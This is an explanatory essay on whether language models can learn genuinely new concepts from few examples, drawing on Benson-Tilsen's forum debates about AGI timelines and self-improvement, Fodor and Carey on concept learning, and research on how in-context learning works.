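# Whether language models can learn genuinely new concepts from few examples, and what recursive self-improvement needs of them

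## The question and how the dispute began

People usually need only two or three examples to learn the economic idea of moral hazard. A cyclist who has insured a bicycle stops bothering with the second lock. A bank that expects the government to rescue it makes riskier loans. Most people can then spot the pattern in new cases on their own, such as hikers who set off in worse weather because they carry a rescue beacon. They can also use the idea to predict that the cyclist would probably start using the second lock again if the insurance made the cyclist pay the first part of any loss.

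Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can discuss moral hazard fluently, but they had thousands of documents to learn it from. AI forecasters disagree about whether such a model could do what the person did with an idea absent from its training text. This ability is *online conceptual learning*, which means gaining a new concept during use, from few examples, and applying it well beyond those examples. Some forecasters think that language models have little of this ability and that this limits how capable they can become. Others think a model can become capable enough to start *recursive self-improvement* by using concepts that people have already written down. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems do more of the work in the next round.

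Much of the argument uses the term *sample efficiency*, which means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives human examples such as learning to drive in a few dozen hours, working out the rule of a visual puzzle from a couple of solved cases, learning a new job, and finding the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem. It then asks whether these are all the same skill, and they may well not be. The driver builds up a habit over weeks, while the puzzle solver finds a rule in a minute and may never need it again. Learning a concept like moral hazard is different from both, because the person remembers the idea and keeps finding new uses for it for years. A model could match people at puzzles and still be worse than them at learning such concepts.

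### Where a model can hold something new

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it computes is a probability:

p(next token | text so far, weights)

The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in the network, often many billions of them. The text so far is what is in the *context window*, the stretch of text the model can process at one time, including its own output. One run of the network from input to output, called a *forward pass*, produces one token, which the surrounding software adds to the text before running the network again. Anything new therefore has to reach the model through its weights or its text. Notes can also be stored outside the model, but they reach it through the text.

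Suppose scientists in a laboratory come up with a new idea about why their experiments keep failing, and one of them explains it to a model with three examples. If the model then applies the idea to a fourth case, it has done *in-context learning*, which means picking up a task or rule from the context window while its weights stay the same. Every word that the user or the model adds changes the context. The text stays available until the conversation ends, or until the conversation outgrows the window and the software drops or shortens the older text. The window also holds the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The model can therefore use a distinction it drew many steps earlier, but only while that text remains in the window.

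Notes kept outside the model last longer. The model, or a program around it, can save a summary of the laboratory's idea to a file and keep it there indefinitely, but the summary has no effect until something copies it back into the context window. In the next conversation, the model has no knowledge of the idea beyond the summary. Any details left out are lost, and the model can get no more from the summary than it can learn from text in its context. Saving notes therefore stores the idea without making the model any better at understanding it.

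The weights change only in training, and developers normally leave them alone once a model is in use. Training has several stages:

- *Pretraining*, the first and largest, has the model predict a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions an optimization procedure shifts the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable.
- *Fine-tuning* is any further training that changes the weights of an already trained model, often on a much smaller and more selective set of examples.
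- *Reinforcement learning* lets the model make attempts, scores them with a grader or an automatic check, and makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. Nobody has to write out the right answer beforehand. Developers usually apply it after pretraining, so it is in effect another form of fine-tuning.

A change to the weights lasts until further training overwrites it, applies to every conversation with every copy of the model, and takes up no room in the context window. But it is hard to make precisely. An older Stanford HAI article, *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?*, quotes Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, on how this differs from ordinary software. A programmer who finds a bug can fix the faulty line of source code, whereas the developers of a language model do not know which of its billions of weights to adjust, and retraining the whole model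 takes a lot of time and money.

*35 Thoughts About AGI* reports a common view that models need many examples to learn a concept in training but can pick one up quickly from the context window. Only what a model learns in training lasts beyond that context. People do not seem to have such a sharp divide between quick and lasting learning. A scientist who can explain a new idea on Monday still knows it on Friday, without having read a thousand documents about it. Research on *continual learning* aims to close this gap by enabling models to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills after their first training, without losing what they learned earlier.

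### Benson-Tilsen's claims about language models

On 8 July 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, published *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he meant something that changes the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out and then using the results. He gave a 3 to 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive within 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075, and told readers not to take the figures too seriously. He thought humanity probably still lacked some of the ideas needed. The success of language models had not changed his mind, and the post explains why, but he called them scary and thought they should lead people to expect AGI somewhat sooner.

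He grants that the models' concepts resemble human ones in that a model can, within some range, combine them in new ways and draw new deductions from them. But he calls these concepts fixed and partial. They do not grow, and a model does not rework them to fit a new setting. In his view, any trained model will therefore fail to recognize or use new analogies past some point, which he places well short of what people can manage. Such a model might recognize moral hazard in cases about insurers, banks and even hikers, then miss one that a person would find no harder.

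He also thinks a model's concepts are mostly "in the data", though he admits this is vague. His evidence is that when he names something models cannot do in conversation with people who regard them as nearly AGI, they tend to reply that it wasn't in the data. This is weak evidence, because someone who believed more data would fix the problem would give the same reply. He says further training does add concepts, but these are also partial, and the model needs far more examples to learn them than a person would.

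Benson-Tilsen argues that a model's fluency is not the evidence of understanding that it would be in a person. If a person produces certain sentences about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, a listener can safely conclude that the person has a feel for the objects being described. The person could recognize the same structure in a new place, or add a property to it and have some sense of what would still hold. The same sentences from a model do not support that conclusion. He attributes this to developers optimizing models for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in example data. The better signs of understanding tend to take a long time and be hard to score, and there are few demonstrations of them to train on. In a later comment he compared the situation to that of a search engine user who did not know that people had written the results, and who might marvel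 that a computer could now produce first-rate poetry from a few keystrokes.

The comparison with a search engine is a fair warning against inferring understanding from a model's output, but it can't show that the model lacks understanding. A search engine returns text that already exists, and the dispute is about how far a model's answers go beyond its training text.

Benson-Tilsen rejected continual training as a solution. Even a model that never stopped training, he wrote, would not quickly pick up new analogies, create new concepts or rework old ones, so long as the training and architecture stayed similar to those in use. More training of the same kind would still produce only partial concepts and require a great deal of data. In the laboratory's case, three examples would give ordinary training very little to work on. A thousand documents about the idea might well put it into the weights,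 but the scientists' new colleague could learn it without that many.

This reflects his more general complaint about arguments of the form "we just need X", where X might be continual learning, memory or self-play. A working example of an idea can be much weaker than the idea at full strength. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but he regards the self-play of children, or of evolution, as far richer in structure. By the same reasoning, a system that updated its weights every night would count as continual learning but might still learn very differently from a person.

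The essay offers no experiment to support these claims, and readers challenged him on them. One asked how he knew, given that a user can teach a model a new game in a single session and see it follow the rules. That example involves the context window, so it doesn't refute the claim about continual training, which concerns the weights. It is a stronger challenge to the broader claim that a model's concepts are fixed. In the comments under TsviBT's post, Nick Tarleton agreed that fixed, partial concepts would probably keep language models from being AGI in the essay's sense, but was not convinced that a solution was far off. Tarleton suggested that some clever form of continuous training might need little conceptual progress, and that if it learned less efficiently than people do, brute force might make up the difference.

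Benson-Tilsen replied that "poor sample efficiency" can refer to two different arguments. The first is that a model would need orders of magnitude more data or computing power than a person to do AI research. The second is that people have some set of mental algorithms that lets them both learn quickly and produce new ideas, and that a system which gains its skills only through enormous amounts of data has given little sign of having such algorithms. He mainly meant the second argument. Cheaper computing would greatly weaken the first but not the second. The second argument removes a reason to believe that models have this ability, but it does not prove that they lack it. Benson-Tilsen said in the same discussion that he did not rely heavily on sample efficiency, and that a system's need for a great deal of data was no strong sign that AGI was far off.

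Reviewing the essay later, he wrote that he still believed basically all of it. Asked what he expected AI not to do soon, he named three things: coming up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, doing insightful science on its own, and matching the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. He had earlier suggested an experiment that would keep one physical concept, angular momentum, out of a model's training text.

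### Three questions in one dispute

Another reader of the essay, who had until recently regarded weak online conceptual learning as a "big obstacle" to AGI, replied to explain why they had changed their mind. This reader thought people were still better at this, but that skilful use of the concepts already in books should be enough for recursive self-improvement. Benson-Tilsen answered that he did not think models used existing concepts skilfully. He also regarded quick concept learning as a strong sign that a system had the properties that make it dangerous, and was not claiming that weakness at it was an obstacle.

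The two sides are partly answering different questions. The dispute contains three, and the answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

Experiments can test whether language models can learn new concepts, but the result may depend on where the learning happens. A model might easily learn an idea from its context but have no good way to store it in its weights. The result will also depend on what counts as new.

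**Does a failure to learn new concepts limit what a model can do?** That depends partly on whether the weakness is an isolated gap or a symptom of something wrong in how the model learns. People can often make up for an isolated gap by explaining the concept, keeping it in a file of notes that carries over between sessions, or training the model on more data. If the weakness is a symptom, as Benson-Tilsen suspects, those measures fix only the case at hand, and the problem recurs in the next one.

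Whether recursive self-improvement requires learning new concepts from few examples depends at least as much on how AI research advances as on the models. A system that forms no new concepts of its own could speed up the field a great deal if most progress comes from careful engineering and running many experiments with known methods, but not if progress depends on a few deep ideas. A model that did form new concepts might still make no progress without enough computing power.

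Benson-Tilsen's list of the responses he has met shows how easily these questions are confused. Some people tell him that "concepts" are not a useful category and that rising test scores are a good enough guide. Others say that current training can already produce whatever concepts a model needs, or that future research will make this possible, perhaps by building something like curiosity into reinforcement learning. These responses all concern whether models can learn new concepts, or whether that is the right question. Another group says that the "convex hull" of existing concepts, roughly everything that can be reached by combining them, is already enough to start fast and unbounded self-improvement. People in this group can accept all his claims about how models learn and still expect self-improvement to start. He disagrees with them about the research itself, because he doubts that self-improvement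 can continue without limit unless AI comes to help with every part of the work, including the slow work of finding really new ideas.

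## What makes a concept new

Whether language models can learn new concepts depends on what counts as a new concept, which Benson-Tilsen had trouble saying. In the comments under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Adele Lopez asked him what a model would have to do within three years to make him expect AGI much sooner. Lopez's suggestions included solving a mathematical problem with a new definition that people found useful, and reasoning correctly with a wide variety of concepts absent from the model's training data after seeing a few examples of each.

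He thought both descriptions were too broad. A short script could generate definitions of mathematical spaces by the rule that every subset with property P also has property Q, filling in P and Q from a long list. He guessed that some of these definitions would be new and even useful, but said he would not be very impressed. He would have been impressed if a model, rather than a mathematician, had invented one of the usual definitions of curvature.

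To illustrate learning from examples, he imagined two lists, one of things that are red and smaller than a microwave oven, and the other of things that are bigger or not red. He had not tried it, but he expected a model to work out the rule, put a new item on the right list, and infer that anything on the first list is red. He would be surprised and impressed, though, if a model that had never trained on statements about angular momentum could answer questions about it correctly, given some examples and time to think. He called angular momentum a "new thing under the sun" in a way that "red and smaller than a microwave" was not.

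Angular momentum measures how much rotation an object carries about a chosen point. It stays constant unless something exerts a twisting force, so a skater spins faster after pulling in both arms, and a planet speeds up as it swings closer to the sun. For a small object the formula is

L = r × p

where r is the object's position relative to the chosen point, p is its momentum (mass times velocity), and × is the cross product, an operation that turns two arrows in space into a third at right angles to both. The formula makes the contrast with the microwave less clear, because angular momentum is also a combination of things that a physics student already has.

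Nick Tarleton raised this difficulty more than a year later. He imagined a reasoning model trained without any mention of angular momentum and then shown several problems in which the quantity matters. He had no empirical basis for a prediction, but would be surprised if a near-future model could not notice that r × p recurred and then answer questions about it. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would not be very surprised if a model managed this, and that his own example now looked "very underspecified/confused" to him.

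Benson-Tilsen had not decided whether to remove the cross product from the training data, along with the term "angular momentum" and presumably every later idea that depends on it. He found from a quick look at the history that people had worked on angular momentum in great detail well before anyone developed the cross product explicitly. Keeping the cross product would therefore give the model a tool that the discoverers lacked. But removing it would also remove much of the ordinary mathematics of magnetism, and the model might then fail for reasons that have little to do with forming concepts. Training only on texts from before a certain date avoids choosing the deletions by hand, but it may not solve the problem, because he now thinks that most concepts are big and "smeared out" across intellectual history. There may be no clean way to separate one from the rest of the data.

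In a later written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he separated the origin of an idea from its novelty. He calls an idea *originary* if the thinker formed it rather than copying it from somebody else. An idea that is new to the world is originary for whoever thought of it first, but an originary idea may also be centuries old, because people often reinvent things. He argues that children learn mostly by forming ideas themselves. They learn to think of chairs largely on their own, and then attach the word "chair" to a concept they already have.

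Someone who reads a textbook definition of moral hazard copies the concept, at least at first, but someone who hears only about the cyclist and the bank has to form it. A *holdout test* keeps a concept out of a model's training data and then checks whether the model can learn or find it. Researchers can therefore use it to test for originary concepts even when the concept is old. A model that worked out angular momentum in such a test would add nothing to physics, but it would have formed the concept itself, which Benson-Tilsen says language models do not do.

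He offers no experiment for that claim, and it is hard to say which side ordinary pretraining falls on. Training adjusts the weights until they predict text about chairs, without anyone copying a ready-made concept of a chair into them. Replying to commenters, he granted that models probably already compress their data in ways people do not, and that researchers might extract some concepts from them. He expected those concepts to be "weirdly flat", unsuited to much of what people do with their own.

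### Fodor's argument against concept learning

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onwards that learning cannot give anyone a concept that they could not already express. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) follows the argument through three versions. The argument starts from a kind of experiment that psychologists have run for decades, in which people see objects of different shapes, colours and sizes and work out which count as a "dax". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. The learner tries out rules, compares them with the examples and keeps the one that fits. But the learner could only try "small or red" if they could already think it. The examples changed what the learner believed about daxes, which Fodor called belief fixation, but added nothing to what the learner could think.

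A primitive concept, one that has no definition in terms of other concepts, is even harder to account for. To test a hypothesis about it, the learner would need a hypothesis that already contains the concept, and nothing the learner has can supply one. Testing therefore never enlarges the set of hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, since no Python program can let Python express something it could not express before. They point out that the argument also covers neural networks, because a network's design determines in advance which weight settings are possible, and training only picks one of them.

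In 1981 Fodor added that almost no ordinary word has a satisfactory definition in simpler terms. This seemed to imply that people are in some sense born with the concept of a carburetor, though he said he was not convinced. By 2008 he was more certain, and argued that people cannot learn even the concept "green or triangular", because forming the hypothesis they would test already requires that concept.

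Applied to AI, Fodor's argument would imply that neither language models nor people can learn new concepts, which would leave any difference between them unexplained. His premise that all learning consists of testing hypotheses is also doubtful. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answered the 2008 version of his argument partly by pointing to other ways of learning, such as memorizing something or hearing it from someone else.

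The developmental psychologist Susan Carey also rejects that premise, and denies that every new concept has to be a logical construction out of old ones. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) gives the example of a person who sees a kangaroo for the first time. Without a definition, the person can form a concept that means roughly "the same kind of animal as that one". Everything the person first believes about kangaroos is open to revision, even the belief that they are a kind, since the animal might have been a mutant raccoon.

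### How children learn what "seven" means

Carey's main example, learning to count, takes much longer. Soon after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the first number words and go through the motions of counting, but they need another one and a half to two years to learn how counting gives the number of things. A child first learns what "one" means, then learns "two" seven to nine months later, followed by "three" and sometimes "four". After that, the child suddenly understands all the other number words they can recite.

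Carey explains the leap by a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping. The memorized list starts out as a placeholder that means no more to the child than "a, b, c, d". Infants can keep track of about three separate objects and have a rough sense of larger amounts, but neither ability can represent exactly seven. At some point the child notices that counting three things ends on "three", the word the child already uses for that many. The child then draws an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object to the set. Extending this analogy gives "seven" a meaning based on its place in the list. She regards the concept as a new primitive because the child never defined it in older terms.

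Carey reports a similar leap in Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years. Alex could label sets of one to six objects and the written numerals 1 to 6. He then learned names for the numerals 7 and 8, and learned that 8 was bigger than 7 and 7 bigger than 6, but nobody paired the new numerals with objects. The first time the researchers asked him how many objects were in a set of seven, he gave the right word. When they asked him to pick out sets of seven or eight, he got 11 of 12 right. Carey argues that this cannot be hypothesis testing, because Alex never got feedback. The lack of feedback does rule out learning by correction, but Alex may have favoured the simplest continuation of a pattern he knew, which a learner that prefers simple hypotheses would also do.

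Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model that learns to count by testing hypotheses after all. Each hypothesis is a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The 15 ingredients include checks for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, operations such as taking one member out, logical words such as "not" and "if", and a command that moves to the next word on the count list. A program can also call itself. The model ranks programs by the rule

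P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is higher for programs that predict which words speakers use for which sets. The second is higher for short programs and lower for those that call themselves. The researchers took the frequency of each number word from transcripts of speech to children between 20 and 40 months old.

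With little data, the model prefers a program that knows only "one". As data accumulate it moves to programs that also know "two" and then "three", and after that it jumps to this one:

- If the set has one member, answer "one".
- Otherwise take one member out, count the rest, and answer with the next word on the list.

Given three cups, the program takes out one and then another, labels the remaining cup "one", and steps forward twice to "three". The same two lines work for any number on the list. When the researchers supplied data in which counting started again after five, so that six objects went with "one", the model learned that system instead. The ordinary numbers were therefore no more built in than the alternative. The order of the stages matches children's over a very wide range of settings, but the timing of the jump depends on how heavily the researchers penalize programs that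 call themselves. Without that penalty, the jump comes too early, soon after "one".

Piantadosi and colleagues concluded that novelty comes from combining old pieces in new ways. Carey replied that their model does not bootstrap, because the pieces it started with could already express the meaning of every number word. She also doubts that children learn this way. The model considered over 11,000 hypotheses even with a conveniently small set of pieces, and a child knows many other things that could be part of a hypothesis.

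Das, Cheyette and colleagues tried to meet her objection in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* with a model that invents a new type of number symbol. For a child who knows "three", the steps from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three" each match the addition of one object. The model uses this match to store the meanings more compactly as "one more than the previous word", then extends the pattern past the point where it can represent the objects visually. It fits a finding that the 2012 model does not predict: extra practice at counting up to three helps children make this extension sooner, although they already know those words. However, the model searches among 75 candidate systems and starts with a general ability to define things recursively, so Fodor could have said that the new system was expressible all along.

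### What a definable concept saves

Fodor's standard is that a new concept should let a mind express something it could not express before, and it may be that no human concept can meet it. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning they could carry out every possible computation given unlimited time and memory. They argue this partly because people can learn and reason about other Turing-universal systems. If concepts are computations, a Turing-universal mind cannot gain expressive power by learning a new one.

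Real minds, however, have limited memory. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a thought that needs six. If it names two groups of three symbols each, it can form the same thought with two symbols. In practice it has gained a concept that was out of reach, even though the concept can be fully defined with the old symbols. A language model has comparable limits, since the computation in each forward pass and the length of the context window are both bounded.

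A definable concept can also save a great deal of searching. Suppose a learner has 10 primitive operations and the solution to a problem is a sequence of 8 of them. The number of sequences of that length is

10^8 = 100,000,000

Now give the learner one new concept that packs 4 of those steps together. The solution becomes 5 steps long, with 11 operations to choose from at each step:

11^5 = 161,051

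That is about 620 times fewer candidates, yet the learner could have written out every one of them with the original 10 operations.

The concept helps only if the solution uses it. Otherwise the learner has to search 11^8, or about 214 million, sequences of 8 steps, more than twice as many as before. Guessing the concept would not help either, because there are 10,000 possible groups of 4 operations, and a full search with each of them would cover 1.6 billion candidates. The learner needs another source for the concept, such as earlier problems or a person who has already solved some. A copied concept shortens the search just as much as an originary one, which supports the forecasters who think that existing concepts can take AI a long way. Their case is weaker in fields where nobody has found the right concept yet.

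Compression gives a rough test of whether a concept is worth keeping. Suppose a concept takes 40 bits to spell out and 4 bits to name, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Spelling it out n times takes 40n bits, while defining it once and then naming it n times takes 40 + 4n bits.

| Times used | Spelled out every time | Defined once, then named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 bits | 44 bits |
| 2 | 80 bits | 48 bits |
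| 10 | 400 bits | 80 bits |

Naming a concept saves space from the second use on. Most people would gain nothing from a name for "red and smaller than a microwave", because they will never need it again, though a warehouse that kept small red goods on their own shelf might. Angular momentum is clearly worth naming, because physicists use it for planets, gyroscopes and atoms. On this account, Benson-Tilsen's two examples differ in how much people use them, and both can still be combinations of older concepts. But compression leaves out part of what he means by understanding. He also wants a model to revise its idea of a thing when it learns new facts about it, and a shorthand can save many bits without ever changing.

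AI systems could form useful abbreviations of this kind before today's chatbots. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a program that learns to solve programming tasks, many of them from five to ten examples. The program finds common parts in its solutions and adds them to its language as new functions. Then it trains on made-up problems to get better at using them. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of automatic programming, contrasts this with systems that keep nothing from one problem to the next. DreamCoder built basic vocabularies for vector algebra and physics, though it started from operations its designers supplied.

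### Combination, search and what children build

Raemon, who also commented on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, thinks creativity is mostly combination and that novel concepts are not the main issue. On this view, very clever people can handle more complexity at a time, have better building blocks (including blocks for making more blocks), and search more efficiently for the ones they need. Raemon thinks current models have basically all the tools for generating ideas that a moderately smart person has, but are not good enough at noticing when they are doing a fake version of the work or at pursuing a plan for a long time. Raemon expects a great deal of varied training, with supporting software, to fix this.

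The search calculation partly supports this view, since a single good building block made the search about 620 times smaller. But the calculation started with that block already available, and finding one may be the hard part. Raemon anticipated this problem, asking whether Benson-Tilsen thought that efficient search was the important thing and that nobody had a working version of it.

Benson-Tilsen argued in reply that differences between people reveal little about what matters in human intelligence, because nearly all children already have nearly all of it. He said adults fail to appreciate how much a child does to construct a world. He also questioned why anyone would think models have the tools of a moderately smart person.

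Neither offered evidence about models in this exchange. Research on counting only partly supports Benson-Tilsen's claim about children. In the last step of learning to count, a child goes from understanding three or four number words to understanding the whole list at once, which is an impressive construction. But this step comes after a year or more of hearing number words, and Carey thinks children start with inborn concepts of objects, agents, goals and approximate quantity. Number is therefore a poor example of learning a concept from a few cases, even in people.

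### Four grades of newness

Sorting concepts into four grades of newness is more useful than a yes-or-no definition, which would have to draw an arbitrary line somewhere between the microwave and angular momentum.

1. A new label gives the learner a name for something it can already pick out. If "dax" turns out to mean "red", the learner has gained a word and little else.
2. A new combination joins familiar concepts. "Red and smaller than a microwave" belongs here. So does fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which people vault across a canal on a pole, which most readers can grasp from that one description.
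3. A new abstraction shortens later work. The learner keeps it because it makes other problems easier, often in areas far from the original examples. Moral hazard is one, and so is angular momentum for a learner who already has the cross product.
4. A new framework is a set of connected concepts that also changes what some of the older ones mean. Carey (2004) gives the history of number as an example. The concept at first covered only positive whole numbers, and mathematicians later extended it to zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers such as pi.

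A tester can check whether a learner has acquired a label or a combination by asking one question about a new case. To detect an abstraction, the tester has to set more problems, preferably unlike the examples, and see whether the learner solves them with less work. In research this can take years, because other people have to find uses for the idea, so the ideas in recent AI proofs are hard to judge.

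A single success at the third grade would not satisfy Benson-Tilsen. He told another commenter that he would think the end was substantially nearer if a model created new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a comparable rate, in a field that needed them. He has since conceded that models may plausibly form some impoverished originary concepts, a few of them new to the world, but says this does little to change his overall view.

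## What a model can learn from its context while its weights stay fixed

The quickest way to teach a language model something is to write it into the context window. Suppose a user invents the word "dax" for cases of moral hazard. The user writes that a cyclist with an insured bicycle is a dax, and so is a bank that expects a rescue, but a cyclist who bought a second lock after a theft is not. The user then describes hikers with a rescue beacon and leaves the label blank. A capable model will probably write "dax", even though its weights haven't changed.

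Most language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. The examples affect the answer in five steps:

1. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. Each layer multiplies that vector by some of its fixed weights to produce three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents.
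3. The layer compares the query of a later token, such as the last one before the blank, with the keys of the tokens before it. Closer matches get higher scores.
4. The layer averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and adds the result to the later token's vector. A small network then processes each vector separately, and the next layer takes over.
5. After the top layer, the last token's vector determines the probability of every possible next token. The examples have altered that vector, so "dax" is now far more probable.

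Researchers call the comparing and averaging *attention*. In symbols,

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where q is the later token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of an earlier token, and d is the length of the query. With only two earlier tokens, scores (q·k/√d) of 2 and 0 would give them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The software usually keeps the keys and values in memory, in a store called the key-value cache, so that the network need not compute them again for each new token. Whatever the network has worked out from the examples is in this cache, and it disappears when the conversation does.

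### Choosing among rules the model already has

Attention explains how examples can change an answer, but not why they should improve it. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) traced the improvement to the documents in the pretraining data. A recipe continues as a recipe for several paragraphs, so a model that identifies the type of document early can predict the rest better. They proposed that a model treats a prompt the same way, inferring the hidden concept that the examples share. In-context learning also appeared when they trained small networks on artificial text with this kind of coherence.

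The Bayesian version of this idea is

p(y | x, D) = Σ_h p(y | x, h) p(h | D)

where D is the set of examples, x is the new question, y is a possible answer, and h is a rule that might have produced the examples. Each rule makes its own prediction, and the model averages the predictions according to how probable each rule is given the examples. As in the computer model of learning to count, that probability is proportional to p(D | h) × p(h). The second factor, the *prior*, is how probable the rule was before any examples.

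Suppose a learner considers only two rules for generating numbers. "Even numbers to 100" has 50 members and a prior of 0.9. "Powers of two from 2 to 64" has 6 members and a prior of 0.1. If each example is drawn at random from the rule's members, then every power of two is evidence for the second rule, which would produce it with probability 1/6 instead of 1/50.

| Examples so far | Even numbers | Powers of two |
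|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 16, 8 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 0.015 | 0.985 |

After three examples the odds favour powers of two by about 64 to 1. The learner's probability that the next number is 32 has risen from 3.5 to 16 percent, and its probability for 10 has fallen from 1.8 to 0.03 percent. The learner had both rules from the start, although this looks like quick learning from very little data.

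Now suppose the true rule is "twice a square", which gives 2, 8, 18, 32, 50, 72 and 98. The first 18 rules out powers of two, and the learner becomes certain that the rule is even numbers. Even after a thousand examples, none of which is 10, it will still expect 10 as often as 18. Its hypotheses don't include the true rule, so that rule has a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise its probability. With a prior of one in a million, "twice a square" would be about as probable as even numbers after seven examples and about 380 times as probable after ten.

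Fodor made the same point about people, that they can choose among hypotheses by testing them but can't gain new ones that way. But it is hard to say which rules have a prior of zero for a neural network, because nobody writes out a list of rules for it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) studied this with small transformers and problems simple enough to calculate the ideal answer. In one problem, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It can do well by memorizing the urns used in training and working out which one the balls came from, or by counting the colours drawn so far, which also works for new urns.

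The two strategies can give very different answers. If the training urns were 90 percent and 10 percent red and the new urn is 70 percent red, a memorizing model's estimate will settle at 90 percent, while a counting model's will approach 70 percent. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing model and those trained on many behaved like the counting model. They got similar results with two other kinds of problem. With an intermediate number of tasks, a model first learned the general strategy and then lost it with further training, as the benefit of memorizing came to outweigh its extra complexity.

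So a model can give a task a nonzero prior even if the task was absent from its training data, provided that training was varied enough. The general strategy is still limited, since a model that can count balls from any urn has learned only about urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports that training on many similar tasks can produce a specialized solution, which works on new tasks of the same kind but not on other kinds.

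Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, distinguish an unfamiliar instruction from an unfamiliar task. A speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", while a model that has read a lot of code may associate the word with undoing a change. If the model already knows the task and the user keeps to the same word, the examples can make up for the odd instruction. Under the assumptions of their proof, the error after N examples is eventually at most

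β e^(−αN) + ε

where β depends on things that do not grow with N, such as the prior and the strange instruction. The rate α depends on how easily the examples distinguish the intended task from its nearest rival, and ε is the amount by which the real model departs from the ideal calculation. The first term shrinks quickly as examples accumulate. This is the situation with "dax", if the model already has the concept of moral hazard and only the word is new.

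But no number of examples will let a model select a task with a prior of zero. Tong and colleagues argue that the model may still carry out such a task as a series of familiar steps. For example, a learner without the rule "twice a square" could write down 1, 4 and 9 and then double each one. Errors in the steps add up, so a single weak step can spoil a long task. Tong and colleagues also assume that somebody has already supplied the plan, and much of the dispute over new concepts is about finding that plan.

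### Recognizing a task and learning one

A model that labels film reviews correctly after a few examples may have learned the task from them, or it may only have recognized a task it had seen many times in pretraining. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated these two abilities by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets. In one condition, they assigned the ordinary labels at random, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". The examples then showed what kind of task it was, but not which label went with which review. In another, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so the model had to learn what each label meant from the examples.

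With random labels, even a small version of GPT-3, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. It was recognizing the task and using what it had already learned. Larger models and more examples brought little further improvement. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many examples they were given, but large ones improved steadily. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well as it did with correct, ordinary labels. The improvement was smaller on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

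This shows that large models can learn a pairing from the context, rather than only recognize a task they already know. But they already had the concepts of a positive and a negative review, so they learned only new labels for a familiar distinction. Pan and colleagues say that a model might be matching the new pattern to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced kind of recognition.

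The two abilities also seem to compete. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both during pretraining and found that the stronger the competition, the worse the model was at in-context learning overall. When they combined two small models in a way that adapted to each one's strengths, the pair outperformed a single model more than twice as large.

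### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using a procedure called gradient descent. A transformer can produce the effect of a few such steps while its weights stay fixed, through changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes during a forward pass. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed this for problems where the model must find the straight-line rule connecting pairs of numbers.

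Take the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule y = 3x, and ask for y when x is 4. A learner that assumes y = wx and begins with w = 0 can improve w by

w ← w − (η/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where N is the number of examples and η is the step size. With η = 0.2, the first step raises w from 0 to 1.5, the second to 2.25 and the third to 2.625. The answers for x = 4 are therefore 6, 9 and 10.5, on the way to the correct 12.

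After the first step, the prediction for a new input x is (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). This has the same form as attention without the exponentials, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as the keys, and the example outputs as the values. One simplified attention layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers on random problems of this type without specifying a method, and a single layer performed identically to one step. Models with several layers matched several steps, and some did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

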